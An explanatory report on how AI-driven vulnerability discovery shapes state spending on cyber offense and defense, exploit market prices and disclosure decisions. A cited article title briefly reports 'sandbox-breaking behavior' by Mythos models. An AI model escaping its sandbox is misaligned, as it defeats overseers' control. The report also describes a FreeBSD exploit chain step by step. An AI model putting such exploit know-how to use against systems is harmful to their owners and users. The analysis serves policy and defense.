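# State Funding of Offensive and Defensive AI Capabilities, and the Disclosure Rules That Could Balance It

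## Offensive and defensive uses of the same AI capability

Governments fund both breaking into computer systems and protecting them. Intelligence services and armed forces pay for break-ins to spy on adversaries or disrupt their operations, while protection is largely the job of other agencies with their own budgets and staff. Both kinds of work start from errors in software, and since 2026 artificial intelligence has been able to find such errors in large numbers and turn many of them into working attacks. A state that funds this capability has to decide how to divide it between attack and defense, and whether to tell software makers about the errors it finds. Disclosure rules, which require or encourage finders to report errors, are one possible way to keep states from favoring attack. Most of the public evidence concerns cyber operations and the United States, so conclusions about other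 countries, or about other dangerous uses of AI, are much less well supported.

### The path of a flaw

A vulnerability is a flaw in software or hardware that lets someone make it do things its owner did not intend. *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview’s cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) describes a 17-year-old example in FreeBSD, a free operating system for servers. The flaw is in its NFS service, which shares files over a network. One routine copies data from an incoming message into a block of memory 128 bytes long. The copy starts 32 bytes in, leaving room for 96, but the only length check allows up to 400. Anyone on the internet can therefore write up to 304 bytes past the end of the block, into memory that determines which instructions the processor runs next.

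A zero-day is a software flaw that the software's maker does not know about and so has not patched. To do damage with it, an attacker needs an exploit, meaning working code or a method that uses the flaw to gain access or cause harm. The FreeBSD exploit needs more than 1,000 bytes of malicious data where only 200 fit, so it sends the data in six messages and ends by adding the attacker's key to the list of keys that give full control of the machine. Claude Mythos Preview, an AI model from the US company Anthropic, found the FreeBSD flaw and wrote this exploit with no human help after the opening request.

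Whoever holds such a flaw can retain it, keeping it secret for their own use, or disclose it, reporting it to whoever can fix it. A state that retains the FreeBSD flaw has a way into every machine with the vulnerable service, but it also leaves its own hospitals and companies open to anyone else who finds the flaw. A finder who discloses a flaw normally gives the maker time to fix it before publishing the details. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) sets out a convention of publishing 90 days after discovery or, if a patch arrives sooner, about 45 days after the patch.

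A patch protects users only once they install it. The time between a flaw becoming known and users having the fix in place is called the patch gap, and during it attackers can compare the old code with the new to find the error and exploit it. Carlini and colleagues tested how much AI speeds this up by giving Mythos Preview 100 known memory flaws in the Linux operating system. The model selected 40 as promising and produced a working exploit for more than half of those. *Mythos and the Evolving Cyber Landscape*, a report from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank, cites a tracker on which the average time from disclosure to confirmed exploitation fell from 2.3 years in 2018 to 20 hours in April 2026. That average covers only flaws that someone exploited, so it overstates the danger of a typical one. Patch installation has not sped up to match. In a 2024 survey of 150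 operators of industrial equipment, which IAPS also cites, only 15 percent applied patches monthly or more often, and nearly half gave fear of downtime as a reason.

### Why one system serves both sides

The search for vulnerabilities is the same whoever runs it. Carlini and colleagues placed a program and its source code in a container cut off from the internet and, in a one-paragraph prompt, essentially asked the model to find a vulnerability. The model read the code, formed a guess, ran the program to test the guess and wrote a report. To spread many copies over a large project, the researchers first had the model rate each file from 1 to 5 by how likely it was to contain an interesting bug, and started with the highest-rated files. A final copy filtered out trivial reports. An intelligence agency trying to break into a foreign ministry's servers would follow the same steps in the same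 order, and would differ from a defender only in what it did with the result.

Even writing the exploit is partly defensive work. A reviewer reading the FreeBSD code might have assumed that a standard safeguard, a marker value that reveals when data has overrun its block, made the flaw harmless. Only an attempt at a real attack showed that the safeguard did not cover that routine. Defenders with thousands of reports to sort need to know which describe exploitable flaws, and the surest way to find out is to try to exploit them.

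Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, came close to being a model that could repair software but not attack it. It was good at finding flaws, but when given vulnerabilities in the Firefox browser's JavaScript engine, it produced a working exploit only twice in several hundred attempts. Mythos Preview succeeded 181 times on the same test, although Anthropic had not trained it to write exploits. Carlini and colleagues attribute the jump to general gains in coding, reasoning and autonomy, which also made the model better at writing patches. Developers can still give different users different access. *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that Anthropic now sells one underlying model as Fable 5.2, which is for the public and has filters that block exploit writing, and as Mythos 5.2, which is for organizations it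 has vetted.

Governments are among the users. *Anthropic's Mythos found flaws in classified US systems during a government test* (Constantin, 2026) cites an unnamed US official who said that Mythos had found vulnerabilities in classified government systems during an authorized test, which is a defensive use. Elly Rostoum, writing for the Center for European Policy Analysis (CEPA), notes reports that the National Security Agency (NSA) also uses the model. The NSA both spies on foreign networks and helps protect American ones, so its access alone does not show which purpose it uses the model for.

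Attackers and defenders have different work to do after finding a flaw. An attacker needs one flaw that works against one target, while a defender has to confirm the flaw, report it, write a patch that breaks nothing else, and install it on every affected machine. However, layered protection still stops many attacks. Mythos Preview found numerous Linux flaws that an outsider could trigger over a network, but after several thousand scans it had not turned any into a working remote exploit. It did succeed with attacks that start from an ordinary account on the machine.

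Whether AI favors attack or defense overall therefore depends on how quickly flaws are repaired, and informed people disagree about the answer. Carlini and colleagues expect defenders to win in the long run, after a rough transition. They cite the precedent of the fuzzer, a tool that feeds a program random input until it crashes. People once feared that fuzzers would help attackers, but they are now routine in defense. The comparison is only partly reassuring, since a fuzzer finds crashes but a human expert still has to write the exploit. IAPS is more pessimistic and argues that defenders cannot keep pace, because attackers have stronger incentives to automate and fewer obstacles.

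### Mythos Preview and Project Glasswing

Anthropic announced Mythos Preview on April 7, 2026. In about a month of testing, the model found thousands of vulnerabilities that the company rated high or critical in severity. Human experts checked 198 of the reports and agreed exactly with the model's severity rating in 89 percent of them. The model could also find and exploit zero-days in every major operating system and web browser. Company engineers with no security training asked the model for an exploit in the evening and had one by morning.

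Anthropic did not release the model to the public. It gave early access through Project Glasswing to about 50 organizations that build or maintain critical software, so that they could fix their products before rivals built comparable models. Anthropic reported that these partners had found more than ten thousand high- or critical-severity flaws by May 22. Mozilla fixed 271 flaws in one version of Firefox, over ten times as many as it had found two versions earlier with Opus 4.6. In June, Anthropic invited roughly 150 more organizations to join (*Expanding Project Glasswing*, 2026).

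Anthropic also scanned open-source software itself, and here the count at each stage is public. On its disclosure dashboard Anthropic (2026) gave these totals for all its Claude models as of November 2:

| Stage | Findings |
|---|---|
| Candidates the models reported | 37,966 |
| Reviewed by outside security firms | 6,376 |
| Confirmed as real | 6,009 |
| Reported to maintainers | 5,087 |
| Patched by maintainers | 629 |

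Not every report went through the stages in order. Anthropic sent 3,225 of the reports to maintainers without outside review, while no one has yet written up many of the confirmed flaws. Maintainers had patched only about one in eight of the flaws reported to them, and the listed patches may not have reached many users. Some maintainers had asked Anthropic to slow down.

In *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026), the security firm VulnCheck could attribute 442 entries in the public catalog of vulnerabilities to Anthropic, about 0.5 percent of the year's total, and found that attackers had exploited two of them. The maintainers of curl, a widely used tool for transferring data, rejected 19 of 34 reports from Anthropic's newer scanning service. This is a good reason not to assume that all 37,966 candidates are dangerous flaws. The low number of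 attacks is weaker evidence, since it covers only flaws that the finder reported, and early reporting is supposed to prevent attacks. It doesn't show what the same model would yield for someone who kept the findings secret.

Capabilities have improved since April. Pogorelec reports that Mythos 5.2 rediscovered 89.6 percent of 1,829 published vulnerabilities in Anthropic's own test, though a model may partly remember flaws that are already public. A cyber range, a simulated network built for practice attacks, avoids that problem. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) built its hardest range without deliberately including a way to break in. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that the two OpenAI models, with their safeguards switched off, broke through it in every completed run. Such abilities also spread quickly. AISI found that recent open-weight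 models, which anyone can download and run, match the cyber performance of closed models released four to seven months earlier.

### A stockpile of flaws and a stockpile of capability

Before these models, a state's stockpile was essentially the vulnerabilities it had found or bought and kept secret, with the exploits to use them. Each vulnerability can suddenly lose its value when the software's maker patches it or someone else finds it. IAPS describes an alternative for states with enough computing power, which is to run specialized AI systems that find flaws in a particular target's software when needed. The state then holds the means to find vulnerabilities rather than a stock of them: access to a capable model, the computers to run it at scale, and operators who know what to aim it at.

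A state that can find a new software flaw within days gives up less by reporting one than a state with a list of flaws it cannot easily replace, so it has less reason to keep the flaw secret. It also has less to show an overseer, because a contract for model access contains no flaw to review until someone runs a search. A list can be reviewed item by item, as happens under the US procedure for deciding whether to keep or report a vulnerability. Software makers can patch a reported flaw, but they cannot issue a patch that removes the state's ability to find more.

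AI capability does not make the list obsolete, because an operation that must start tonight needs an exploit that already works. Software can also have fewer flaws left to find if its makers search it with equally good models. Pogorelec quotes Brian Grinstead, an engineer at Mozilla, as saying that each round of work with Claude models had left fewer and subtler bugs to find in Firefox, although Mythos 5.2 still roughly doubled its predecessor's discovery figures. Producing exploits on demand works best against software whose flaws nobody is fixing, so its usefulness depends partly on what states spend on defense.

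### Three meanings of the funding asymmetry

People who say that states favor offense may mean any of three things. They may mean a level gap, in which a state spends more on offense than on defense in a given year; a growth gap, in which the offensive budget rises faster than the defensive one; or a shortfall, in which defense gets so little that one more dollar spent on it would prevent more than a dollar of expected damage.

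A state can have one of these without the others. A hypothetical state that spends $4 billion a year on offense and $10 billion on defense has no level gap. If offense grows by 20 percent a year and defense by 5 percent, it has a growth gap, and offense will overtake defense in the seventh year. Neither comparison determines whether it has a shortfall. Perhaps $10 billion already buys every defensive measure worth its cost, or perhaps the country's hospitals run on unpatched machines and spending $15 billion would pay for itself. Cutting the offensive budget to zero would not reduce such a shortfall unless the money moved to defense.

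AI can create a shortfall in defensive funding even if budgets don't change, because making exploits cheaper and quicker to produce raises expected damage and therefore the amount of defense worth buying. Defense is currently limited by the labor available to check and fix flaws, so a grant that pays only for more scanning may count in full as defensive spending but prevent little harm. Where secrecy allows, published budgets can show whether offensive and defensive spending differ in level or growth. Detecting a shortfall also requires an estimate of the damage that further defense would prevent, including losses to companies and households that don't appear in government accounts.

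## How exploits are bought and what AI does to their price

Intelligence agencies find some flaws themselves and buy others. DeSombre Bernsen (2025), in *Crash (exploit) and burn*, a study for the Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank, describes an international trade that grew into a billion-dollar industry over about 20 years and that US agencies increasingly rely on. Prices affect the balance between offense and defense because they determine how much access to foreign networks a given budget can buy and influence whether a researcher who finds a flaw sells it or reports it. AI has made flaws much cheaper to find, but finding the flaw is only part of what a buyer pays for.

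### Three outlets for a flaw

A researcher who finds a flaw can take it to the company that makes the software, to a broker or contractor that supplies governments, or to criminals. Many software makers run bug bounty programs, which pay outsiders to report flaws. These programs are legal and open to beginners, and HackerOne, which runs them for other firms, had about 600,000 registered users in 2020. To fix a flaw, a company mainly needs to know where the error is, so a report can earn a reward without a working exploit.

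Companies that supply governments pay for flaws that stay secret. They usually want a working exploit, and for a well-protected target such as a modern phone they want a chain of exploits that each get past one layer of protection. Few people can build one. DeSombre Bernsen's interviewees estimated that thousands of people worldwide could find a zero-day and write an exploit for it, but that only the low hundreds could do it well.

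Criminals can profit from an exploit through theft or extortion, but they seldom need a zero-day. A deceptive email, or an exploit for a known flaw that the victim has not patched, is cheaper and often works. A researcher who sells to criminals also risks prison and cannot go to court if the buyer does not pay. These outlets overlap. Some exploit suppliers have ties to criminal groups, and brokers sometimes buy from insiders. Lawfare reports that a former manager at the exploit maker Trenchant received a seven-year sentence in February 2026 for selling exploits to a Russian broker.

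### How a sale works

An exploit is hard to sell because a buyer cannot judge it without knowing the details, and a buyer who knows the details no longer needs to pay. The seller can demonstrate the exploit on a device the buyer has prepared, without handing over the code. A third party can also test it, but DeSombre Bernsen notes that the tester may be a competitor who can steal the technique. Some firms instead sell a spying service, which they keep running for an agreed period without showing the customer how it works. According to *Vulnerabilities Equities Process*, a briefing by the US privacy group EPIC, the FBI got into a locked iPhone in 2016 on similar terms, without buying the rights to the technical details.

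Government buyers also test how often an exploit fails, since a failed attempt can leave traces on the target's device. Testing takes time, and the software maker may find and patch the flaw in the meantime. Buyers can shift the risk of an early patch to the seller by paying part of the price on acceptance and the rest over the following months if the flaw remains unpatched. Paying in stages also discourages the seller from selling the exploit to others, because each additional user makes it more likely that someone will notice the attack and report the flaw.

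For the same reason, sole use of an exploit is worth more than shared use. But exclusivity is hard to verify, because two researchers can find the same flaw independently. A buyer who sees someone else using the exploit it bought cannot tell whether the seller cheated or another researcher found the flaw. DeSombre Bernsen concludes that governments can almost never be sure a capability is theirs alone.

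Secrecy also wastes government money. Some US agencies do not tell suppliers which products they want to attack, so a firm can spend months on an exploit that nobody will buy. Other agencies have paid a flat fee for a firm's whole catalog to hide which item they wanted, although interviewees thought rising prices were making this less common. Some agencies are so possessive that their suppliers avoid selling even unrelated exploits to another agency. Joint purchases are rare because moving money between agencies takes too long, so one government may pay twice for similar access.

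### What buyers pay and what researchers receive

A former official of the White House's Office of the National Cyber Director told DeSombre Bernsen that a researcher who does not know the going rate might sell a good bug for $100,000, and that it could cost $750,000 to $1 million by the time it reaches a government customer. At those prices, the finder receives 10 to 13 percent of what the government pays. Much of the difference goes to middlemen. Government buyers are hard to identify, many contracts require security clearances that small firms and foreigners do not have, and a broker without a direct customer may sell to another broker.

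DeSombre Bernsen also reports that an exploit for a widely used product can take 6 to 18 months of full-time work. At $100,000 per sale, that comes to $67,000 to $200,000 a year, before counting projects that fail. These figures are informative but imprecise, because they come from about 30 mostly anonymous interviews in a trade where DeSombre Bernsen has worked herself. The markup is one person's estimate of the American market before the AI models of 2026.

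Companies advertise much higher prices for the best exploits. Crowdfense, a broker, offered up to $3 million for the most valuable phone exploits in 2019, and in April 2024 it raised its offer for iPhone zero-days to between $5 million and $7 million. In October 2025 Apple doubled the top reward in its bug bounty program to $2 million, with bonuses that could take a payment above $5 million. These are maximums for rare, complete exploit chains, and typical payments may be far lower. The rise fits DeSombre Bernsen's account, in which developing an exploit takes longer now than the days or weeks it took in the early 2000s.

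Public figures for a government's total spending are even scarcer. EPIC cites a Washington Post report that the NSA spent $25 million on buying zero-days in 2013. At 2025 delivered prices, that would buy 25 to 33 exploits. The NSA may have bought many more, since prices were probably lower in 2013. The $25 million also excludes everything the agency developed itself.

The gap between rewards and broker prices matters most to researchers who can finish an exploit. Suppose a software maker offers $50,000 for a report, and a broker offers $300,000 for a reliable exploit, half on acceptance and half after a year if nobody has patched the flaw. If the flaw has a 50% chance of staying unpatched that long, the broker's offer is worth $225,000 on average. A researcher with a one-in-five chance of completing the exploit would average only $45,000 from the broker, so reporting the flaw pays more. An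 expert who nearly always succeeds would earn far more by selling. Rewards therefore tend to attract many people with ordinary skills, while government money attracts the few who can build exploit chains.

AI could change that division. If a model raised the ordinary researcher's chance of success from one in five to one in two, the broker's offer would be worth $112,500 on average, and selling would pay better than reporting. Software makers cannot easily match the brokers' prices. A maker that raised its reward would owe the higher rate on every qualifying report, including those it would have received anyway, while a broker pays only for the few exploits its customers want.

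Some of the researchers in DeSombre Bernsen's study sell to governments because they believe in the mission, and others enjoy the challenge, so money is not always the deciding factor. Most leave exploit work within ten years for safer jobs in security.

### Geer's proposal to buy every flaw

A government could also use the market for defense. In *Cybersecurity as Realpolitik*, a speech at the Black Hat security conference, the American security expert Dan Geer (2014) proposed that the United States openly corner the world market in vulnerabilities by offering ten times any competing bid, and then publish everything it bought. He expected the high price to draw more people into looking for flaws. Publication would let makers repair their products and make the same flaws worthless to foreign governments that had stockpiled them. Even a seller who disliked Americans would feel pressure to sell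 quickly, because someone else was likely to find the flaw and sell it to Washington.

If the United States bought and disclosed nearly every flaw on the market, its adversaries' stockpiles would lose most of their value, even if it did not know what they contained.

The plan has practical weaknesses. At ten times a $1 million bid, a hundred purchases a year would cost $1 billion. Sellers could also invent competing bids, or ask friends to make them, and officials would have trouble telling real offers from false ones in a secret market. Geer presented his proposals as unfinished and did not address this.

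Geer's main concern was whether flaws are sparse or dense, a question he took from the security writer Bruce Schneier. Repairing one flaw in a program that has six removes a sixth of the ways in, but repairing one in a program that has six thousand changes almost nothing. In the second case, the government would be paying more and more researchers to find flaws that software makers could never finish fixing. Geer believed that flaws were scarce enough for the plan to work. He added that software written by machines might change his analysis, though he could not say in which direction.

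### Estimating how many flaws remain

One way to test for density borrows from biologists, who estimate animal populations by catching animals twice. Aggarwal and Singh, in *The New Era of AI Vulnerability Discovery*, apply the method to software. Suppose a program contains N flaws and a search finds a fraction p of them, so that the number found is n1 = pN. The maker fixes those flaws, and a second search of equal effort finds the same fraction of the remainder, n2 = p(N − n1). Dividing the second equation by the first gives n2/n1 = 1 − p. Since N = n1/p, it follows that

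N = n1² / (n1 − n2).

If the first search finds 80 flaws and the second finds 60, the estimated total is 6,400/20 = 320. Each search found a quarter of the flaws present at the time, and 180 remain after both. Aggarwal and Singh contrast this with a hypothetical AI system that finds 800 flaws and then 720. The proportionally smaller drop implies a total of 8,000, and they argue that flaws were always dense but earlier tools were too weak to reveal it. Both are executives at HackerOne, which sells help with finding and managing flaws.

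The estimate is also sensitive to chance. If the second search had found 68 flaws instead of 60, a difference that luck could easily produce, the estimated total would have risen from 320 to 533. If it had found 52, the estimate would have fallen to 229. The method also assumes that nobody adds new flaws between searches and that all flaws are equally easy to find. In practice, searchers find the easier ones first, so the second search is harder and the formula tends to underestimate the total.

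The formula fails when tested on Firefox, for which Mozilla published the results of two AI searches only weeks apart. In the first, run by Anthropic, Claude Opus 4.6 examined nearly 6,000 files of code and produced 112 reports. The Next Web's *Mozilla patched 271 Firefox bugs found by Anthropic’s Mythos* states that 22 of these were security flaws, 14 of them of high severity. Mozilla fixed them in Firefox 148. The second search, with Mythos Preview, led to 271 fixes in Firefox 150. Putting 22 and 271 into the formula gives 484/(−249), or about minus two flaws, which is impossible.

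The formula fails because the two searches were far from equal. According to Mozilla's *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* (2026), the company had by then built its own system for running models on many machines in parallel. Its staff had already used Opus 4.6 to find dozens more vulnerabilities after the first 22. The jump to 271 therefore reflects the combined effect of a better model, a better search system and more computing, and nobody can tell from these numbers how much each contributed. A valid test would run the same model twice with the same budget, removing the first set of flaws before the second search.

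Mozilla's breakdown makes it easier to judge what the 271 flaws were worth. The company rated 180 of them high, 80 moderate and 11 low. It fixed 423 security flaws that April, compared with 20 to 30 in a typical month of 2025. Outsiders reported 41 of these, and Mozilla found the other 111 by other means or fixed them in other releases, including some that Mythos Preview had also found. Mozilla rates a flaw high when a test produces a telltale memory error, and does not build an exploit to check whether an attacker could take over the browser. Firefox also isolates each website in a restricted process, so an attacker normally has to combine several flaws.

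Bobby Holley, Firefox's technology chief, nevertheless considers the result good news for defenders. In Mozilla's *The zero-days are numbered* (2026), he argues that attackers have benefited from flaws that only a skilled human could find, because they can spend months on a single one, but that defenders can find all of these flaws if machines can find them cheaply. He has seen no flaw from a model that an elite human researcher could not have found, and he concludes that "the defects are finite". A finite number can still be very large, and Mozilla wrote two weeks later that it had not yet found all the hidden flaws in Firefox, though it was pleased with the trend. Holley's argument also depends on people being able to follow the code. If AI writes code that they can't, flaws may multiply as fast as models find them, which is close to Geer's old worry about software written by machines.

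Evidence from less carefully maintained software points toward density. Unit 42's *The Frontier AI Vulnerability Burst* describes an automated search by the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks. In two months the system found 14,090 vulnerabilities in 3,915 open-source projects, and only 85 of them matched entries in public records. Dividing Unit 42's findings by its project counts shows how uneven the distribution is:

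| Language | Projects | Flaws found | Flaws per project |
|---|---|---|---|
| JavaScript and TypeScript | 2,197 | 2,836 | 1.3 |
| Go | 1,636 | 3,281 | 2.0 |
| C and C++ | 39 | 1,925 | 49 |
| Java | 14 | 1,784 | 127 |
| PHP | 17 | 2,740 | 161 |
| Others | 12 | 1,524 | 127 |

The JavaScript and Go projects were mostly small packages, while the others included large web platforms and server programs. Size explains much of the difference, so the table is not evidence that PHP code is worse line for line. According to the table, one purchase of the kind Geer proposed could remove most of the known flaws in a small package but make almost no difference to a large business application.

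Unit 42 also compared several models on the same 14 projects. The most productive found 235 flaws, of which 185 were missed by every other model, and the least productive found 139, of which 93 were unique. This low overlap is some evidence that flaws are plentiful, since the models should have kept finding the same ones if only a few existed, but it could also arise because each model is good at finding different kinds of flaws. Unit 42's parent company sells protection against unpatched flaws, and Unit 42's own system confirmed the findings, with human review only at the end.

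Density also varies between the layers of a single product, and this matters more for Geer's plan than the overall count. If an attacker can enter a phone only by using one flaw in each of three layers, and those layers contain 50, 20 and 2 usable flaws, there are 2,000 possible chains. Fixing a flaw in the first layer removes 40 of them, or 2 percent, while fixing one in the last layer removes half. A government could therefore get good value by buying and disclosing flaws in the scarcest layer even if the product as a whole had plenty. Better design can create such a layer. Mozilla had earlier changed Firefox to block a whole family of attacks on its most privileged process, and the models repeatedly tried that route and failed, according to Mozilla's logs.

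AI weakens the case for paying market prices for the rest. A government with access to a capable model can search for ordinary flaws itself and report them, which avoids the tenfold premium and false bids. Keeping Geer's offer open would invite a flood of AI-generated findings. Paying even $10,000 for each flaw on Unit 42's list would cost $141 million. Publishing them all at once would also help attackers, since maintainers were already far behind on the flaws Anthropic had reported to them.

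### What an AI-found flaw costs

The most widely cited figure comes from the AI Cyber Challenge, a contest run by the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), the US military's research funder. Teams built systems to find and repair flaws in real open-source programs without human help. The organizers had planted most of the flaws. Aggarwal and Singh report that in the 2025 final the systems found 86 percent of the planted flaws and patched 68 percent, up from 37 and 25 percent a year earlier. The systems also found 18 flaws that nobody had planted. The average cost was $152 per task.

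That figure is for an assigned contest task, where the organizers had made sure there was something to find. It is not the price of a zero-day, because searching ordinary software also means paying for all the runs that find nothing. Carlini and colleagues give a more realistic figure for Mythos Preview. They ran the model about a thousand times on OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, and obtained several dozen findings for under $20,000 in total, or a few hundred dollars each. The run that found the most serious flaw cost less than $50, but nobody could have known in advance which run it would be. Turning a known Linux flaw into a working exploit cost them under $2,000.

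These figures cover computing but not the staff who check the results. Staff costs matter more for defenders, who have to repair every confirmed flaw. Over 100 people contributed code to Mozilla's effort. Even with a generous allowance for staff time on top of a few thousand dollars in computing, the total is a small fraction of the $750,000 to $1 million that a government might pay for a finished exploit.

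### Which prices should fall

Prices should fall first for common flaws in software that many people can now search, because supply has grown and a buyer with a good model can produce its own exploits. Software makers also have less reason to reward reports of flaws that their next scan would have found anyway. Outside researchers who used to earn a living from such reports now compete with those scans, and the remaining rewards are likely to go to reports of flaws that take unusual insight to find.

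Reliable chains against hardened phones may hold their price for longer. A government that pays $1 million is also buying testing, stealth, upkeep after each software update, and a supplier it trusts not to sell the chain to anyone else. Cheaper searching doesn't directly replace any of these. If phone and browser makers use the same models to repair their products, usable flaws in the hardest layers may become scarcer. Scarcity compounds along a chain because an attacker needs a flaw in every layer. With a 90 percent chance of finding a usable flaw in each of four layers, an attacker completes the chain about 66 percent of the time. At 30 percent per layer, the chance is below 1 percent.

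However, AI models are also learning to build exploit chains. Mythos Preview could already write browser exploits that its predecessor could not, and several newer models have followed. A state that can build its own chains may stop buying them, and the price would then fall for lack of demand, even if chains remained hard to make. Which effect is stronger depends on whether makers repair the hardest layers faster than models learn to get through them.

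Prices from 2026 would help settle this, but the broker and reward figures above all predate Mythos Preview, and brokers' advertised maximums are a poor guide to what they actually pay. The closest indirect evidence is Google's review of zero-days that attackers used in 2025. Detected attacks through browsers fell to historic lows, while attacks on operating systems increased. Companies that sell spyware to governments kept working on phones and browsers and extended their exploit chains. We would expect this pattern if browser defenses were raising the cost of a chain, but detections would also fall if attackers had become better at hiding.

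States would not necessarily spend less on exploits if each one became cheaper. Suppose an exploit chain costs $1 million and there is a 4 percent chance each month that a patch makes it useless. It lasts 25 months on average, so continuous access costs $40,000 a month. Now suppose AI cuts the price to $600,000 but also helps defenders find the flaw, raising the monthly chance to 10 percent. The chain then lasts 10 months on average, and continuous access to the same target costs $60,000 a month, or 50 percent more.

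## When keeping a vulnerability secret is worth the risk

A state that has bought an exploit or found a flaw must weigh access to foreign systems against the exposure of its own users. A short formula shows which quantities the decision depends on. Researchers have mainly tried to measure one of them, the rediscovery rate, and their results are hard to apply to the flaws that states hold.

### The value of a secret

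Suppose a secret flaw brings a state benefits worth b dollars a year, mainly in intelligence. Others may find the flaw independently, or someone may steal, sell or publish it. Let h be the combined yearly rate of rediscovery and leaks, and L the loss to the state's own side when either happens. The flaw may also stop working for unrelated reasons, such as the maker rewriting that part of the program, at a yearly rate d. The discount rate ρ makes a dollar next year worth slightly less than a dollar now.

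Let V be the value today of keeping the flaw until one of these events ends its use. In a short time t, measured in years, the state gains bt and expects to lose hLt. Afterward it still holds a flaw worth V, reduced by the chance (d + h)t that the flaw is gone and by a discount of ρt. So

V = bt − hLt + [1 − (ρ + d + h)t]V.

Subtracting V from both sides and dividing by t leaves

V = (b − hL)/(ρ + d + h).

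The numerator is the net gain per year, and the denominator measures how fast that gain runs out. The formula assumes that the rates stay constant and that the flaw is useless to the state once others have it.

In this invented example, b is $2 million a year, L is $30 million, ρ is 0.05 and d is 0.10. If h is 5.7 percent, the expected loss is $1.71 million a year, the net gain is $0.29 million a year, and V is about +$1.4 million. If h is 15 percent, the expected loss rises to $4.5 million a year and V falls to about −$8.3 million. Because the denominator is always positive, V is positive only when h is below b/L, which here is 6.7 percent. A higher d or ρ brings V closer to zero without changing its sign.

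The benefit b covers only what the state would lose by giving up this flaw, so it may be close to zero even for an important target if the state has another way into the same network. The loss L is an average over everyone who might get the flaw, including researchers who would report it. An average of $30 million could mean that four in five of them do no harm and the fifth does $150 million of damage.

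Disclosure also has a cost, because attackers can exploit the flaw during the patch gap. If D is the harm they do in that time, disclosing the flaw is worth −D to the state, and it should retain the flaw whenever V exceeds −D. For D smaller than L, the condition becomes

h < [b + (ρ + d)D]/(L − D).

With D at $5 million, the state in the example should retain the flaw if h is below 11 percent, compared with 6.7 percent when disclosure is harmless. The 11 percent limit somewhat overstates the case for retention. If the maker later finds and patches the flaw itself, users go through the same patch gap then, so keeping the secret has only postponed the harm. Counting D as a cost of every such fix lowers the limit to (b + ρD)/(L − D), or 9 percent. The right limit lies between 9 and 11 percent, since some fixes come from routine rewriting that never reveals a flaw.

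### How often others find the same flaw

*Zero Days, Thousands of Nights* (Ablon and Bogart, 2017), a study for the American research institute RAND, gives the best-known estimate of how long an exploit lasts before someone else finds and publishes its flaw. A private group of exploit developers supplied records of 207 exploits from 2002 to 2016, and about 40 percent of the underlying flaws had become public. For the 127 exploits with usable dates, Ablon and Bogart used survival analysis, which accounts for flaws that were still secret when the study ended. The average exploit lasted 6.9 years, with a confidence interval of 5.4 to 8.8 years. A quarter lasted less than about 18 months, and another quarter lasted more than 9.5 years.

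Ablon and Bogart also calculated the share of a stockpile's exploits that would die between regular inventories. They divided the 14 years into equal periods and removed the dead exploits at the end of each. The median share was 5.76 percent for 365-day periods and 0.87 percent for 90-day periods.

People usually quote this 5.7 percent, but it does not fit well with the 6.9-year average life from the same study. That average comes from a model with a constant risk of discovery, which implies a rate of 1/6.9, or 14.5 percent a year. The early losses imply an even higher rate of about 19 percent a year, since a quarter of the exploits were lost within 18 months. The gap arises partly because the 5.7 percent is a median, which gives no extra weight to the years in which many flaws became public. The inventory method also seems to have counted exploits whose status was uncertain, which lowers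 the percentage, while the survival analysis left them out. In the invented example, using 14.5 percent changes V from +$1.4 million to about −$8.0 million, which reverses the decision.

Brown, of the exploit company Exodus, said in Motherboard's *Zero Day Exploits Rarely Discovered By More Than One Group, Study Finds* that exploits had an average shelf life closer to one year and a maximum of three. This may be compatible with the 6.9-year figure, which counted only public discovery. Developers told Ablon and Bogart that most exploits die when the maker changes the code, and less commonly when another researcher finds the flaw. If fixes and discoveries together end an exploit's life after a year on average, d is far above the 10 percent in the example. With h still at 5.7 percent, V would fall from $1.4 million to about $0.3 million.

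Herr, Schneier and Morris (2017), in *Taking Stock*, a Harvard study, measured rediscovery differently. They counted how often two independent parties had reported the same flaw to a software project, limiting the count to serious flaws. The first version, from July 2017, put the rate at 15 to 20 percent, and The Hill's *Study shows hacking techniques harder to keep secret than first thought* contrasted that with RAND's figure. But Google's automated testing system had generated some of the supposed duplicates in the Chrome records, and in other cases one person had reported the same flaw twice. After checking by hand, the researchers published a corrected version in October:

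| Software | Serious flaws | Reported by more than one party | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chrome, 2009–2017 | 1,798 | 195 | 10.8% |
| Firefox, 2012–2016 | 472 | 66 | 14.0% |
| Android, 2015–2016 | 352 | 77 | 21.9% |
| OpenSSL, 2014–2016 | 57 | 2 | 3.5% |
| All four | 2,679 | 340 | 12.7% |

The OpenSSL figure is probably too low. OpenSSL is a library that encrypts much of the world's web traffic. In 2014, two groups independently found its most famous flaw, Heartbleed, within days of each other, but the project's records credit only one of them.

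At 12.7 percent, V in the example is about −$6.5 million. But 12.7 percent is not quite a yearly rate. People have little reason to report a flaw once a patch is public, so the records cover only the time between the first report and the patch. In Chrome, a second party reported 6.9 percent of the flaws within the first month and only about 10 percent within a year. If reports had continued at the first month's pace, the yearly figure would have been about 58 percent. That is surely too high, since duplicates cluster when several researchers follow the same lead or start using the same tool. Still, a flaw kept open for years is probably exposed to rediscovery for much longer than the flaws in this study were.

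Other features of the sample push the estimate up. It includes only flaws that somebody found and reported, so the hardest ones to find are underrepresented. Bugcrowd, a company that runs reward programs, gave Herr and colleagues its own data, in which duplicates were less common for the most severe flaws (16.9 percent) than for the next tier (28.1 percent). Intelligence agencies presumably prefer severe, well-hidden flaws.

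The two studies covered different populations. The flaws in the RAND study came from a small group of specialists who chose them because they made good exploits, and about 60 percent were in closed-source products, chiefly Microsoft's. The Harvard sample came from open-source software that thousands of people examine, and nobody had tested whether each flaw was exploitable. The studies also counted different events. Ablon and Bogart looked for matches between one private collection and the public record, whereas Herr and colleagues counted cases where any two parties reported the same flaw. Given these differences, it isn't surprising that the results differ, and neither figure is clearly better for a government's stockpile.

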